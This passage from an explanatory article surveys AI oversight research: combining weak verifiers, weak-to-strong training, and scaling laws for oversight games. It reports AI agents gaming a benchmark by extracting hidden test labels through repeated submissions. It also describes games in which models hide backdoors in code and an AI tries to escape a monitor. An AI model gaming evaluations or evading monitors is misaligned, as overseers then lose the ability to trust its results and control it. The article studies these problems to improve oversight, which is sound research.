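and similarly for the other pairs. If A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, then the only accuracies above one half that fit are 90%, 80% and 70%. Nobody has had to label a single answer.

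The accuracies then determine how much each vote counts. If A accepts an answer that B and C reject, the odds that the answer is right change by a factor of (90/10) × (20/80) × (30/70), or about 0.96. A majority vote would reject the answer, but with these weights A's vote almost cancels out the other two. Weaver estimates each verifier's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers, discards the least reliable verifiers, and uses labels for about 1% of the questions to estimate how often the generator is right.

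With Llama 3.3 70B as the generator, Weaver averaged 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics tasks, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason. The paper reports that Weaver shrank the gap by 14.5% on average. This probably means 14.5 percentage points rather than a seventh of the gap, because the paper gives the same number for the improvement over the generator's first answer. The team also trained a 400-million-parameter model to imitate the combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut verification compute by up to 99.97%.

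The method assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are unrelated, given whether the answer is right. Suppose that B and C are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time, and A is still right 90% of the time. B and C agree on every answer, and each agrees with A on 66%. The same equations then give B and C an accuracy of 100% and A only 66%, so the method would always follow the less accurate model. Real verifiers are rarely exact copies, but Goel's team found that models share many of their mistakes. Weaver also chose among answers from a generator that hadn't learned to exploit the combined score.

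### Training a strong judge on a weak judge's labels

The methods so far leave the verdict to weak judges. Another approach uses the weak judge as a teacher, and lets a stronger model learn from its labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this problem in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the place of human supervisors and a larger one in the place of a system more capable than they are. Researchers measure success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

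PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible accuracy is what the student reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student is right 70% of the time after training on the teacher's labels and 80% after training on correct labels, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copies all its teacher's mistakes has a PGR of 0.

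A student can do better than its teacher when the student has already learned most of what it needs during pretraining. The labels then only have to indicate which task to do, and the teacher's scattered mistakes may be harder to learn than the rule behind its correct answers.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published by Anthropic in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The teacher and student were Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters. The student's tasks were all forms of judging, either choosing the better of two chat answers or deciding whether a piece of mathematics or code was correct. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings, then worked on it for five days and reached 0.97.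 Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Many of the agents' methods use the student's knowledge to decide which labels to trust. One method looks inside the student for a pattern that behaves like a judgement of which answer is better, and favours training examples where this pattern matches the teacher's label. It then adjusts the student so that its judgements are confident and don't change when the two answers swap places. This method reached a PGR of 0.93.

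Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that in transfer tests the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter about twice the human result. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a percentage point, which could be chance. The team tested only that method there and used a crude way of reading the model's preferences.

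The agents also looked for ways around the problem. One agent working on mathematics found that the most common answer to a question was usually right and ignored the teacher. Agents working on code ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and they disqualified the results they caught.

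The most important limitation of the PGR is that the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked to a server that knew the correct labels. Those labels guided their search, even though the student's training labels came from the weak teacher. Supervisors of a system more capable than themselves would have no such server, and would have to hope that a method that worked where the answers were known also works where they aren't. Weak teaching also requires that the teacher's labels match the right answers more closely than they match any other pattern the student can find. If the teacher consistently prefers answers that only look good, a capable student may learn that preference, and checking the teacher's verdicts for consistency wouldn't reveal the problem.

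### How far a chain of overseers can reach

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how oversight weakens as the difference in ability grows. They treat it as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, the system trying to get past it. Every model plays both roles against the others and receives a separate chess-style Elo rating for each. The Guard's chance of winning is

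P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating)/400)),

so equal ratings give 50%, and a Houdini rated 400 points higher leaves the Guard with about 9%.

The team then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They expect skill at a game to stay flat until a model can play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model has mastered the game. The slope can differ between Guards and Houdinis, and this difference determines which side benefits as models improve.

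There were four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a malicious function in a program that still passes its normal tests. In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates what happens. Estimated success at overseeing a system 400 points higher in general ability was:

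| Game | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A judge guessing at random would be right 50% of the time in Debate, so its much higher figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others. More encouragingly, judges in Debate improved with general ability, while debaters became no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, the Houdinis gained more from general ability than the Guards did. This was because more capable models wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better.

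These estimates already account for a chain of overseers like the one in Christiano's iterated amplification. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Shorter steps are each more likely to succeed, but more of them are needed. The table below applies the formula to invented games in which both ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability.

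| Guard's rating advantage over an equally able Houdini | Difference in ability to cover | Success in one step | Success with the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 points | 9% | 9% (one step) |
| 400 points | 400 points | 50% | 58% (two steps) |
| 400 points | 1,000 points | 3% | 25% (five steps) |

A chain helps only when overseeing is easier than evading at equal ability, but then it helps a great deal. In the first row, dividing the gap in ability into two steps would lower the chance of success to about 6%. Even in a game that favours the overseer, success becomes less likely as the final system gets further ahead of the first overseer. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest looking for forms of oversight that favour the Guard from the start and in which added capability helps Guards more than Houdinis.

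The calculation assumes that a system becomes a trustworthy overseer once the previous one has beaten it in the game, and that failures at different steps are unrelated. If one overseer passes a hidden fault on to the next, the real chance of success could be much lower. The Houdinis in the experiments were also instructed to deceive but not trained to, so they may be weaker than trained ones.

Developers would also have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. If each attempt fails with probability p, and any failure means a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control drops to one half after log(1/2)/log(1 − p) attempts. That is between six and seven attempts at a 10% risk of failure, and about 69 at 1%.
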